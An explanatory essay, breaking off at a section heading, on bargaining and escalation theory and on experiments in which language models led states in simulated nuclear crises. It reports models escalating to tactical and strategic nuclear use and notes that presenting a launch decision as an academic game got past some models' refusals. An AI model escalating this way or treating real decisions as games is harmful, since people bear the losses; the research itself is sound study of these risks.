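# Escalation and miscalculation when AI systems bargain, deter or act under time pressure

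## How bargaining between adversaries ends in conflict

In crisis bargaining, each side can use force, or do the other some serious damage, if they reach no agreement. The theory comes from the study of war between states, and its main question is why adversaries sometimes fight when both would be better off with a settlement. Legal scholars use much the same reasoning to explain why some disputes go to trial when settling would save both parties money. Theorists developed their answers with human leaders in mind. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes how armed forces are now building artificial intelligence into their planning and, in some cases, their weapons, so it matters which of those answers depend on a human being in charge.

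Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, stated the puzzle in the form that much later work starts from. War destroys lives and property whichever side wins, and both sides know this before it begins. In principle, they could agree in advance on something close to the division of territory or power that fighting would likely produce, and keep what the war would have destroyed. Even a government that expects to gain more from a war than it loses should be able to get at least as much from some deal, so that expectation doesn't sufficiently explain why it fights, though people often assume it does.

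### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, say a strip of territory, and that A's share in a settlement is x. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

and B's, by the same steps, is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x, so B prefers a settlement if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x less than p + cB. Every division between p − cA and p + cB therefore beats war for both of them, and this interval is the bargaining range.

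Take p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A will accept any share above 0.50 and B will concede any share below 0.75, so the bargaining range is 0.50 to 0.75. If they settle on 0.6, A gets 0.6 instead of the 0.50 it would expect from war, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.25.

The width of the range is cA + cB, which does not depend on p. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.70 and 0.95. B gets a much worse deal, but a deal is still possible. So neither an imbalance nor a balance of power can explain a war by itself.

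The result needs three assumptions, which Fearon thought fairly weak. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, neither side can prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. Third, the prize must be divisible, or the parties must be able to compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. In the immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, over which prince would take the Spanish throne, the parties treated the prize as indivisible. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize could produce a rational war but doubted that many prizes are indivisible by nature. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems, which are discussed below.

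### Why the parties miss it

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a settlement. Suppose A still believes that its chance of winning is 0.6, but B puts A's chance at only 0.3. A insists on at least 0.50, while B will concede at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. No division satisfies both, although the true range, wherever it lies, is as wide as before. With these costs, the same happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 0.25.

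The Russo-Japanese War began in a similar way in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more than any European power about how much a decade of reform had improved its own army.

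Governments that disagree in this way could both gain by sharing what they know, but Fearon argued that each has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing that its army was good, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Statements about willingness to fight are also hard to believe. If A made smaller demands whenever B promised to resist, B would promise to resist whether it meant to or not, and A would learn nothing from the promise. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St.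 Petersburg".

A state can make itself more believable by doing something whose drawbacks would deter a state unwilling to fight, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that voters will punish its leader for breaking. These acts can also make war more likely. Even where the two sides agree about p, A may not know how much B minds the losses from fighting, in which case every demand A makes risks refusal.

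Commitment problems can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The model represents this as an advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if it strikes second. To keep A from attacking, the settlement must give it more than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. To keep B from attacking, it must leave A less than 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Both would still prefer some divisions to war, but none of these will hold without an enforcer. Fearon doubted that this extreme case is common, since the European powers of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first and had still lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely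 that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements that will hold and makes every other bargaining problem worse.

Shifts in power produce a slower version. Suppose the two sides divide the prize anew in each period, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from p1 now to p2 in every later period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each side gives to next period's payoff compared with this period's. A can offer B the entire prize today, but it cannot bind itself to stay generous once it is stronger. B does better to attack at once whenever

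δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.6 and a one-time cost cB of 0.15, B prefers to fight now if A's chances of winning will rise above roughly 0.67. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not a later attack.

Both mechanisms assume that leaders reason correctly from what they know, but psychological explanations do not. Leaders may believe their own side's rhetoric about the courage of its soldiers. They may also mistake a rival's defensive step for preparation to attack and respond in kind, which is the core of the spiral model. Two competent staffs may read the same intelligence and reach different estimates because the problem is too hard for either. Fearon set such cases aside as failures or limits of rationality, which was reasonable for his purpose. The distinction matters less in a study of real crises, because a miscalculation does the same damage whether a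 bluff or a psychological bias caused it. Johnson treats escalation as fundamentally psychological and perceptual.

Fearon offered his historical cases as evidence that the mechanisms are plausible and did not claim to have tested them. Gartzke (1999) objected in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since many disputes involve private information and end peacefully. On his account, which particular crisis becomes a war is close to random. If he is right, we can use the theory to identify what raises or lowers the risk of war, but not to predict which crisis will become one. The theory would still be useful for assessing how that risk changes when different people, or AI systems, do the bargaining.

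### Threats, resolve and escalation

The cost terms in the model measure what a side would suffer in a war relative to how much it values winning, so a state with a great deal at stake has a small c even if it expects heavy losses. This is how the model represents resolve, the amount of cost and risk a side will bear rather than concede. Finland fought a losing war against the much larger Soviet Union, and Fearon interprets that choice as a way of showing other states how hard Finland would be to subjugate.

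Deterrence uses threats to stop an adversary from acting, as when the United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons during the 1991 Gulf War. Compellence uses threats or limited force to make an adversary act or withdraw, as when NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 until the Serbian government gave in over Kosovo. Compellence is generally harder because the target has to back down visibly, while a deterred state can pretend it never meant to act.

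*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

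Escalation is deliberate when a side means to cross the threshold. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British economy, knowing that this might bring neutral states into the war. Escalation is inadvertent when a side acts on purpose but does not mean to cross the threshold. UN forces advanced into North Korea in 1950 after their governments had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to warn them, but its warnings were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed them. Escalation is accidental when nobody with authority intended the act. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

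Each type of escalation calls for a different remedy. A threat may deter deliberate escalation, but it does not stop the other side from crossing a threshold it cannot see, so the useful step there is to explain the threshold. Accidents call for better control over one's own forces. Real cases can mix the types. In Johnson's example, a third party hacks a nuclear command system under a false flag, and the victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of an enemy attack.

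*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that states rarely go to war by accident and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a serious reason not to treat every incident as a near-disaster. It is less reassuring about systems that can act without authorisation for each act, because in almost all the historical cases a person had to give the order.

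The best-known picture of escalation is the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It ranks the steps between a minor dispute and total war. According to The Harvard Crimson's review (1965), the ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds, and runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn meant the ladder as a list of options and insisted that states need not follow any particular path up it. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he describes a typical crisis as a "competition in risk-taking", in which either side could win by doing more if the other did not match it. He thought the two sides are held back less by the drawbacks of the next step itself than by fear that the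 other side will overreact to it.

A ranked list also lets researchers score how far a player escalated in a simulated crisis, which is one reason the ladder is still used after the Cold War. But the ranking is partly arbitrary. *Dangerous Thresholds* finds no general answer to whether shelling a city is more or less extreme than using gas on a military target. It also points out that nobody climbs a ladder by accident, whereas states do escalate without meaning to. It instead pictures a climber crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

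Scholars also disagree about which actions escalate a crisis. Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, coded who did what to whom in 475 international crises over the past century and estimated whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen the crisis. The data supported neither the classic case for firm threats nor the classic case for accommodation. Duration is an imperfect measure of escalation, since a crisis can end quickly because one side has overrun the other, but the result is still a reason not to assume that tough moves always provoke or always deter.

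### Three places for an AI system

An AI system can enter a crisis in at least three ways, and the theory may fail differently in each. In the first, a decision-support system advises people who still make the decision. It might estimate the chance of winning, interpret an adversary's troop movements or rank possible replies. The bargaining model still describes the government, but its estimates of p and the adversary's c now come partly from software, and an error in either can lead the leader to miscalculate. If both sides buy similar systems, their estimates might converge, which would help, but they might also share the same mistake.

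A delegated system can act for its principal, the person, firm or state it serves, without approval of each act. Some follow a fixed rule, such as "fire if a missile crosses this line", and others exercise something closer to judgement. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". The axiom fits delegated systems less well, because the person made the relevant choice earlier, perhaps without picturing the situation in which it takes effect. The same problem can arise without computers. In 1914 the German chancellor ordered a mobilisation whose inflexible plan sent troops into Belgium, which activated Britain's commitment to defend Belgium while his own diplomats were trying to keep Britain out of the war.

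In the third role, an AI agent negotiates for a principal. It makes offers, issues threats and decides how much of the replies to believe. This creates a new problem for the adversary, which must work out whether a threat reflects the principal's resolve, the agent's instructions or some tendency of the software.

Many recent experiments put language models in these roles. A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. It produces advice, offers or commands by repeating that step. Developers train it first on a large body of text, then on examples and ratings of the answers they want. Whoever deploys it adds written instructions about its role, aims and limits. Both the training and the instructions affect how it behaves, so the same model can be conciliatory or aggressive depending on its instructions.

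### What the theory takes for granted about people

The models above depend on five assumptions about the decision-maker. Human leaders satisfy them imperfectly, so it makes sense to compare AI systems with real leaders rather than with the ones the models assume.

The model assumes that resolve is stable. It gives cA and cB definite values before the crisis starts, and signalling serves only to discover them. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes, however, that American leaders often cannot know how they would answer an attack, for instance on their satellites, until they face one. A language model's resolve may be even less stable if it shifts with the wording of a prompt.

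Fearon also assumes that the decision-maker suffers the losses of war. He deliberately left out leaders who order wars and let soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An AI system suffers none of them, and they affect its choices only as far as its training or instructions give them weight.

Signals work only if adversaries can interpret them. An adversary can learn something from a mobilisation because both governments know roughly what a leader gives up or risks by ordering one. Nobody has comparable experience of what, if anything, an AI system gives up or risks by making a threat.

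Kahn's account of restraint assumes that both sides fear disaster. The main reason he gives for a player to stop escalating is worry that the other side will overreact, and a player without that worry lacks this reason to stop.

Finally, the opponents need time to reconsider. On Kahn's ladder, they decide at every rung whether to climb further. If both sides delegate that decision to AI systems operating at machine speed, meaning that they act and react faster than a person can review and stop them, the systems could pass several rungs before anyone on either side knew there was a decision to make.

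## How language models behave in simulated military crises

Nobody can observe a language model handling a real nuclear crisis, so researchers simulate crises in which models play the leaders of rival states, and record their choices. Most of these experiments delegate decisions to the model, and no person reviews its actions. Models escalated in the best-known experiments, in a few cases as far as nuclear war, and researchers disagree about the cause. Governments that use models for other purposes should expect similar behaviour if the cause lies in the models, but may learn little from these results if it lies in the rules of the games.

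### The experiments of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated a world of eight nations named after colours and loosely based on real countries. In each run, one language model controlled all eight. Some nations were described as seeking to change the world order and others as seeking to preserve it. A run lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation's agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could also send any number of messages. A separate model summarised the consequences for all the nations before the next turn. Some runs began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no conflict.

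Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. All five escalated in some form, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. The simulated nations they controlled tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. In their private reasoning, the models sometimes justified violence as deterrence or by the advantage of striking first. The researchers warned that their prompts probably influenced the results, and that the results are not strong evidence of how such systems act in general.

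Their study had no human players, but in the same year Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Players first decided how freely American forces should use a new automated weapon. After learning that the president had put it in fully automatic mode and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, they recommended a response. The researchers also varied details such as the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

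Developers have long since replaced all the models in Rivera's study, and Lamparth's comparison of models with experts is just as old. Both studies remain useful mainly for their designs, which each have a feature that Payne's later and better-known experiment lacked. Rivera's team told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, and Lamparth's team had people face the same choices as the models.

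### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each model also received a description of the leader it played. Alpha's president was cautious and worried about his image. Beta's premier was unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk.

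On every turn, the model first assesses the situation, including whether the opponent's past actions matched its signals and whether the opponent carries out its threats. It then forecasts the opponent's next move and states its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it publicly announces its intended action and privately selects an action, which may differ from the announcement. It must also explain how the selected action fits its forecast. Neither side sees what the other has chosen for that turn until the program reveals both actions at once.

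The menu has 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight are concessions, one is a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 are diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and 10 are nuclear. Payne numbered them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. The program occasionally raised a nuclear action by one to three rungs to represent an accident.

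At least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in or near the area of fighting, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's cities and its survival as a state. At least one side reached the level of strategic threats in 16 games. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

The rates for individual models are lower than the rates for games, because a game counts as crossing the threshold if either side crosses it. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

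| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (14 seats) | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (14 seats) | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 (14 seats) | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Either side (21 games) | 100% | 95% | 76% | three instances |

Counting each side of each game separately, Claude crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 12 times, Gemini 11 times and GPT-5.2 nine times, for a total of 32 out of 42. These crossings occurred in 20 games, so both sides must have crossed the threshold in 12 games and only one side in the other eight. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

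Some press accounts mix up these figures. 95% is also the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, which adds to the confusion. A press release from King's College London gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes, but omits that nuclear weapons were used in a similar share. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all of the models used tactical weapons in nearly all simulations. Tactical weapons were used in nearly all the games, but not every model used them that often. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios, but Payne's study had no human players. Payne himself wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his short essay on the study,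 that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical use. In the full paper, that figure covers nuclear actions of every kind, and the figure for tactical use and above is 18%.

The label "tactical use" is slightly inaccurate because it covers everything from 450 upwards on Payne's scale, including two rungs, 850 and 950, that are only threats. In one game Claude chose 850, a threat against cities, and listed "staying below actual nuclear use" among its reasons. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike may be slightly below 20. The table also records actions as they stood after accidents. GPT-5.2's 14% for strategic war consists of two cases in which it chose a lower rung and the program raised it to 1,000. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, on the fourth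 turn of a scenario whose instructions said that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

The share of games that cross a threshold at least once is also a crude measure. Six of the 30 options are at 450 or above, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them on one turn in five. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which would give two random players a better than 99% chance of crossing the threshold at least once. The models chose these options less often per turn. Payne counted 28 actions at this level that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 650 actions altogether. Even if both sides had also chosen such an option on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11%. The models used these options sparingly but had many chances to use them, and in most games one use was enough for both the game and the model to be counted.

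The ranking is weak evidence that the models differ. Claude crossed the tactical line in three more seats than GPT-5.2, but if the seats were independent and both models had the same tendency to cross it, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time. The models also faced different mixes of scenarios. GPT-5.2 had six seats without a deadline and eight with one, while Claude had eight without and six with. GPT-5.2 crossed the line in only one of its seats without a deadline but in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings.

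### Why the models escalated

Payne's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. A strategic threat earns much less if neither side has used a tactical weapon yet, which gives players a reason to use one. The models did not see these formulas, but they saw the outcome of every turn and could learn from it. A side that launches a strategic attack can win outright, and the game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides launch on the same turn.

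The scenarios also give players reasons to escalate. In one, allies will defect if the player backs down. In another, whoever holds more territory on turn 15 takes an entire mineral concession. A third concerns the survival of the player's regime, and its text includes the words "all options must be considered".

These rules also narrow the bargaining range, which is only as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In Payne's game, fighting uses up military forces, but deaths and ruined cities don't affect the score. A player that cared only about the score would lose almost nothing by fighting, so almost no division would be better for both sides than fighting. The mineral concession also can't be divided, and neither side can offer compensation for it. A perfectly rational human player told to win this game might also use nuclear weapons.

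League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, came across the same possibility almost by accident in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had models play two nuclear-armed states in a military crisis over an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. The states carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

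The behaviour changed just after the objective did, and the moves were apparently still free-form, which suggests that models can resort to nuclear weapons even when no menu offers that option. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they name neither the model nor the exact number of runs. They say their cases cannot settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in both its aims and its moves, and they do not know which difference mattered. The contrast is also less clear than it looks, because Payne never wrote an explicit objective into his code. His scenarios describe what winning and losing would mean and leave the model to infer its objective.

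Older research also suggests that the games themselves may contribute to escalation. A 2021 study by Emery, cited by Rivera and colleagues, found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Those programs were not language models, so training on texts about nuclear strategy could not explain the result. Emery suggested that computer models give too little weight to the non-material costs of war.

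The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the models behaved differently under the same ones. In the alliance scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini reached a strategic threat and ended after 16 turns, while the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base and ended after 19. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 against itself produced the one game without nuclear use. Payne similarly defends his design by arguing that the models would have converged on similar behaviour if the Cold War setting had dictated the results. The differences show that the model matters, but they don't rule out an effect of the setting, which can make every model more aggressive and still leave differences between them.

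*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that language models may escalate in simulated crises because of the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, but much less has been written on how to end a war after limited nuclear use or how to tolerate a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing it. Officials express their doubts in private, where developers cannot collect them. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a more warlike version of strategy than the one leaders practise. Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear policy and war games, consider this explanation plausible but do not claim to have tested it.

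One observation by League and Dawson fits the idea that models repeat patterns from their training text. In a set of Napoleonic war games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation, and a model that has read a great deal about Cold War crises might do the same in a nuclear crisis. However, giving Red a new objective changed the result, and if League and Dawson used the same model throughout, its training text had not changed. The three companies also presumably train on much of the same public writing, so training text does not easily explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained in games where Claude was not. Training text may provide the moves a model considers once it is trying to win, while the objective may determine whether it tries to win.

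Safety training might explain some of the restraint. Training on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback) tends to reward calm, harmless answers. Payne suggests that it taught GPT-5.2 to value de-escalation for its own sake, and that only strong pressure can overcome this preference. He acknowledges that this can't be proved from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie describe him as proposing that the training makes models escalate, but his hypothesis is closer to the reverse. Rivera's study included a version of GPT-4 without this training. Because that version had a smaller memory, it also received a shorter record of past events than the other models, so training was not the only difference between them.

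The models may also have escalated because they recognised that they were in a game. People do this too, and League and Dawson list a strong bias towards action among the known problems of human war games. In one of Payne's games, Claude, playing a president, reasoned that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which suggests it was treating the crisis as an exercise. Gemini's boasts about its unpredictability repeat, almost word for word, the description of the leader it was playing. Some of what Payne calls the models' personalities may therefore be acting. Rivera's models escalated after being told that the consequences were real, which counts against this explanation, though the nations were named after colours and this may have shown the models that the scenario was fictional.

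The clearest evidence that presenting a decision as a game changes how models respond comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), an experiment with nine models. Two fictional nations, only one of which has nuclear weapons, compete for a fictional resource called oranium. The model reads a fixed history of nine rounds, then picks a level of pressure from 0 (passing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). When the researchers asked directly whether to launch, several models refused to answer, particularly Claude Sonnet. When they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine answered. The games may therefore show only what models do once they treat the situation as a game. Calling the decision a game was also enough to get past the refusals, which is a problem if an official describes a real decision as an exercise.

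The stated objective looks like the most promising explanation for the extreme results, because it is the only one that anyone has altered and then seen the behaviour change, though only in a handful of runs. The four explanations could also all be true at once. A model could recognise a game, try to win it because the instructions say so, and draw its tactics from Cold War books until its safety training stops it one step below the highest level of escalation.

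### An experiment that would separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose to start with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. They would vary whether the model picks its moves from a menu or writes its own, and whether it sets its own aims or receives them, which gives four versions of the game. They have tried the two with free-form moves, and Payne's game is close to the version with a menu and assigned aims. The version with a menu and no assigned aim is the least explored. If models mostly avoid nuclear weapons in that version, the menu alone isn't responsible for nuclear use in Payne's game.

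They expect to need a few hundred runs. Suppose a team does 400 runs, 100 of each version, and roughly half end in nuclear use. The standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05 for each version's rate and about 0.07 for the difference between two rates. A true difference of 20 percentage points would be statistically significant about four times in five. League and Dawson saw a much larger difference between their second and third versions, so the experiment should detect it easily if it is real.

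It would leave out the training text, the safety training and the role-play. Researchers could test each one by extending the design and holding everything else constant.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | No assigned aim, settling the dispute on one's own terms, avoiding war | Nuclear use rises and falls with the aim |
| Action menu | Menu or free-form moves | More nuclear use with the menu, whatever the aim |
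| Training text | Further training on accounts of restraint and war termination | Less escalation under the same rules |
| Safety training | The same model before and after it | Less escalation after it |
| Role-play | An academic game, a staff exercise, an apparently real decision | Different choices about the same facts |

None of these extensions is easy. Developers rarely give outsiders access to a model as it was before safety training. Researchers also can't be sure that a model will treat a decision as real just because they say it is. They would have to report refusals separately, because if the most cautious models refuse to take part when the decision seems real, the remaining answers will make models in general look more aggressive than they are.

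An easier but partial way to test the influence of the training text is to change the language of the prompt. In the oranium experiment, which was designed for this, every model received the same history in several languages. The second half of the paper's title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", suggests that the answers differed in Japanese. Panda and Reddie's explanation would predict such a difference, because Japanese writing about nuclear war differs a good deal from English writing about it. But safety training may also work unevenly across languages, so the test cannot completely isolate the effect of the training text.

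The mix of options on the menu is worth testing separately, because a model with several moderate ways to show resolve might take longer to choose an extreme one. A third of Payne's options are nuclear. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) offers much finer steps at the low end. In its simulated Taiwan crisis, the opening choices for the United States include cutting semiconductor exports to China by 10%, by 50% or completely.

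League and Dawson point out that every run of a model shares the same biases, so repeating one version of a game thousands of times would only give a more precise measurement of a quantity that may be misleading. They also want researchers to store the model locally, because a vendor can update a hosted model in the middle of a study. But the models researchers can store may not be the ones that governments use.

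### What the games can show

The games are good evidence about the models tested, at least under the conditions used. They show that current training does not reliably keep a model from recommending or choosing nuclear use in a fictional crisis, and that a model that looks restrained in one version of a game may not be in another. Anyone testing a model for military use should therefore vary the objective, the options and the description of the task rather than rely on a single score.

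It is unclear whether this holds for the newest models. Newer versions have replaced all three models that Payne tested, as he expected, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of his game on models released since mid-2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation and arms control, but it is a different test. A rerun would be fairly easy because Payne has put his code online. With the same scoring and scenarios, it would show whether the models' behavior has changed, but not why they escalate.

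Payne doesn't think anyone will hand nuclear decisions to a language model. He is more concerned about models that advise human decision-makers, and the games are relevant but incomplete evidence of how those would behave. Such a model also receives a description of a crisis, an aim and often a list of options, so its recommendations may depend on the aim, as the players' moves seem to. An official who asks how to settle a dispute on favourable terms could get harsher advice than a colleague who asks how to keep the same territory without a war, and neither would see the other's answer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that speed and lack of emotion, often cited as strengths of AI, can be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders need to imagine the opponent's position and give tempers time to cool.

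The games leave out the person who receives the advice. That person might reject an extreme recommendation or follow it with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues feared officials would when they came to rely on such systems. Finding out which happens requires games that include both people and models. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which made Russia's decisions under a prompt that required it to weigh its aims against the risk of escalation. This tested the model as an opponent, not as an adviser. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), from the CIA's journal, describes games closer to that advisory role, in which intelligence officers use AI assistants in their own work and report what helps. Researchers could measure how assistants affect escalation by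 giving them to some teams at random and comparing those teams' decisions with the others'.

The games are least informative about real crises between human leaders. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat models playing each other as a war game, since war games exist to study human judgement under pressure. League and Dawson want to widen the definition to include any decision-maker, but agree that such games reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of how often real crises between nuclear powers would lead to nuclear use. None has so far, though Payne adds that this record is short and that restraint might fail under enough pressure.

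More realistic scenarios don't solve this problem by themselves. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes simulations of an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. He ran hundreds of iterations and found that nuclear use, when it occurred, was mostly limited, and that stalemates and pauses were more common than decisive victories. He gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred. He is reassured that human exercises led him to similar conclusions about when leaders would use nuclear weapons. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had already given the model some of the material he was checking it against. Its inputs included doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and he had required it to weigh escalation against restraint.

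League and Dawson suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play, with decisions in historical crises and with human players in the same game. But optimal play depends on the payoffs the designer chose, a model may simply remember the historical case, and the human players have no experience of fighting a nuclear war.

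## Hidden resolve and failed bargains

Players in Payne's nuclear game, like governments in a real crisis, have to guess how far their opponents will go. Uncertainty about the other side's resolve can alone make it worthwhile for a government to make a demand that carries a high risk of war, even if that government knows the odds of winning, reasons correctly and would rather settle.

States A and B are again bargaining over a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 to A. This time A does not know how much B minds the losses from fighting. If B counts them as only 0.1, it is resolute and will concede up to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the prize. If it counts them as 0.3, it will concede up to 0.9. A makes a single demand, and B accepts unless it would do better by fighting.

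A should demand either 0.7 or 0.9. Asking for less than 0.7 gives something away for no reason. A resolute B refuses anything above 0.7, so if A is going to exceed that figure, it may as well ask for the most that a weaker B would give. Demanding 0.7 yields 0.7 for certain. If q is the probability that B is the weaker type, demanding 0.9 yields on average

q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.4q

which is more than 0.7 whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.6 the higher demand is worth 0.74, so A makes it and accepts a 40% risk of war. A gains only 0.04 on average by gambling. A war would cost the two sides 0.2 between them, so the gamble destroys 0.08 on average, twice what A gains.

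Write cR for the resolute type's cost of fighting and cW for the weaker type's. In general, A gambles if

q > (cR + cA) / (cW + cA)

A state that would suffer more from war is more careful. If cA were 0.3, A would gamble only when q was above two thirds. Suppose A's government tells an AI system to choose the demand and win as much of the prize as possible, and the system ignores the losses from war. It acts as if cA were 0 and gambles whenever q is above one third. At q = 0.4 it demands 0.9 and accepts a 60% risk of war. The government does suffer the losses, so that demand is worth only 0.66 to it on average, less than the 0.7 it could have had for certain.

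A cannot rely on B's claim to be resolute, because a weaker B that passes for resolute keeps 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1. If A could learn B's type some other way, it would demand 0.9 from the weaker type and 0.7 from the resolute one, and there would be no war. At q = 0.6, A would then get 0.82 on average instead of 0.74. A therefore has good reason to study whatever makes B's decisions, and if that is an AI system, A first has to know what to look for.

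### Where an AI system's resolve comes from

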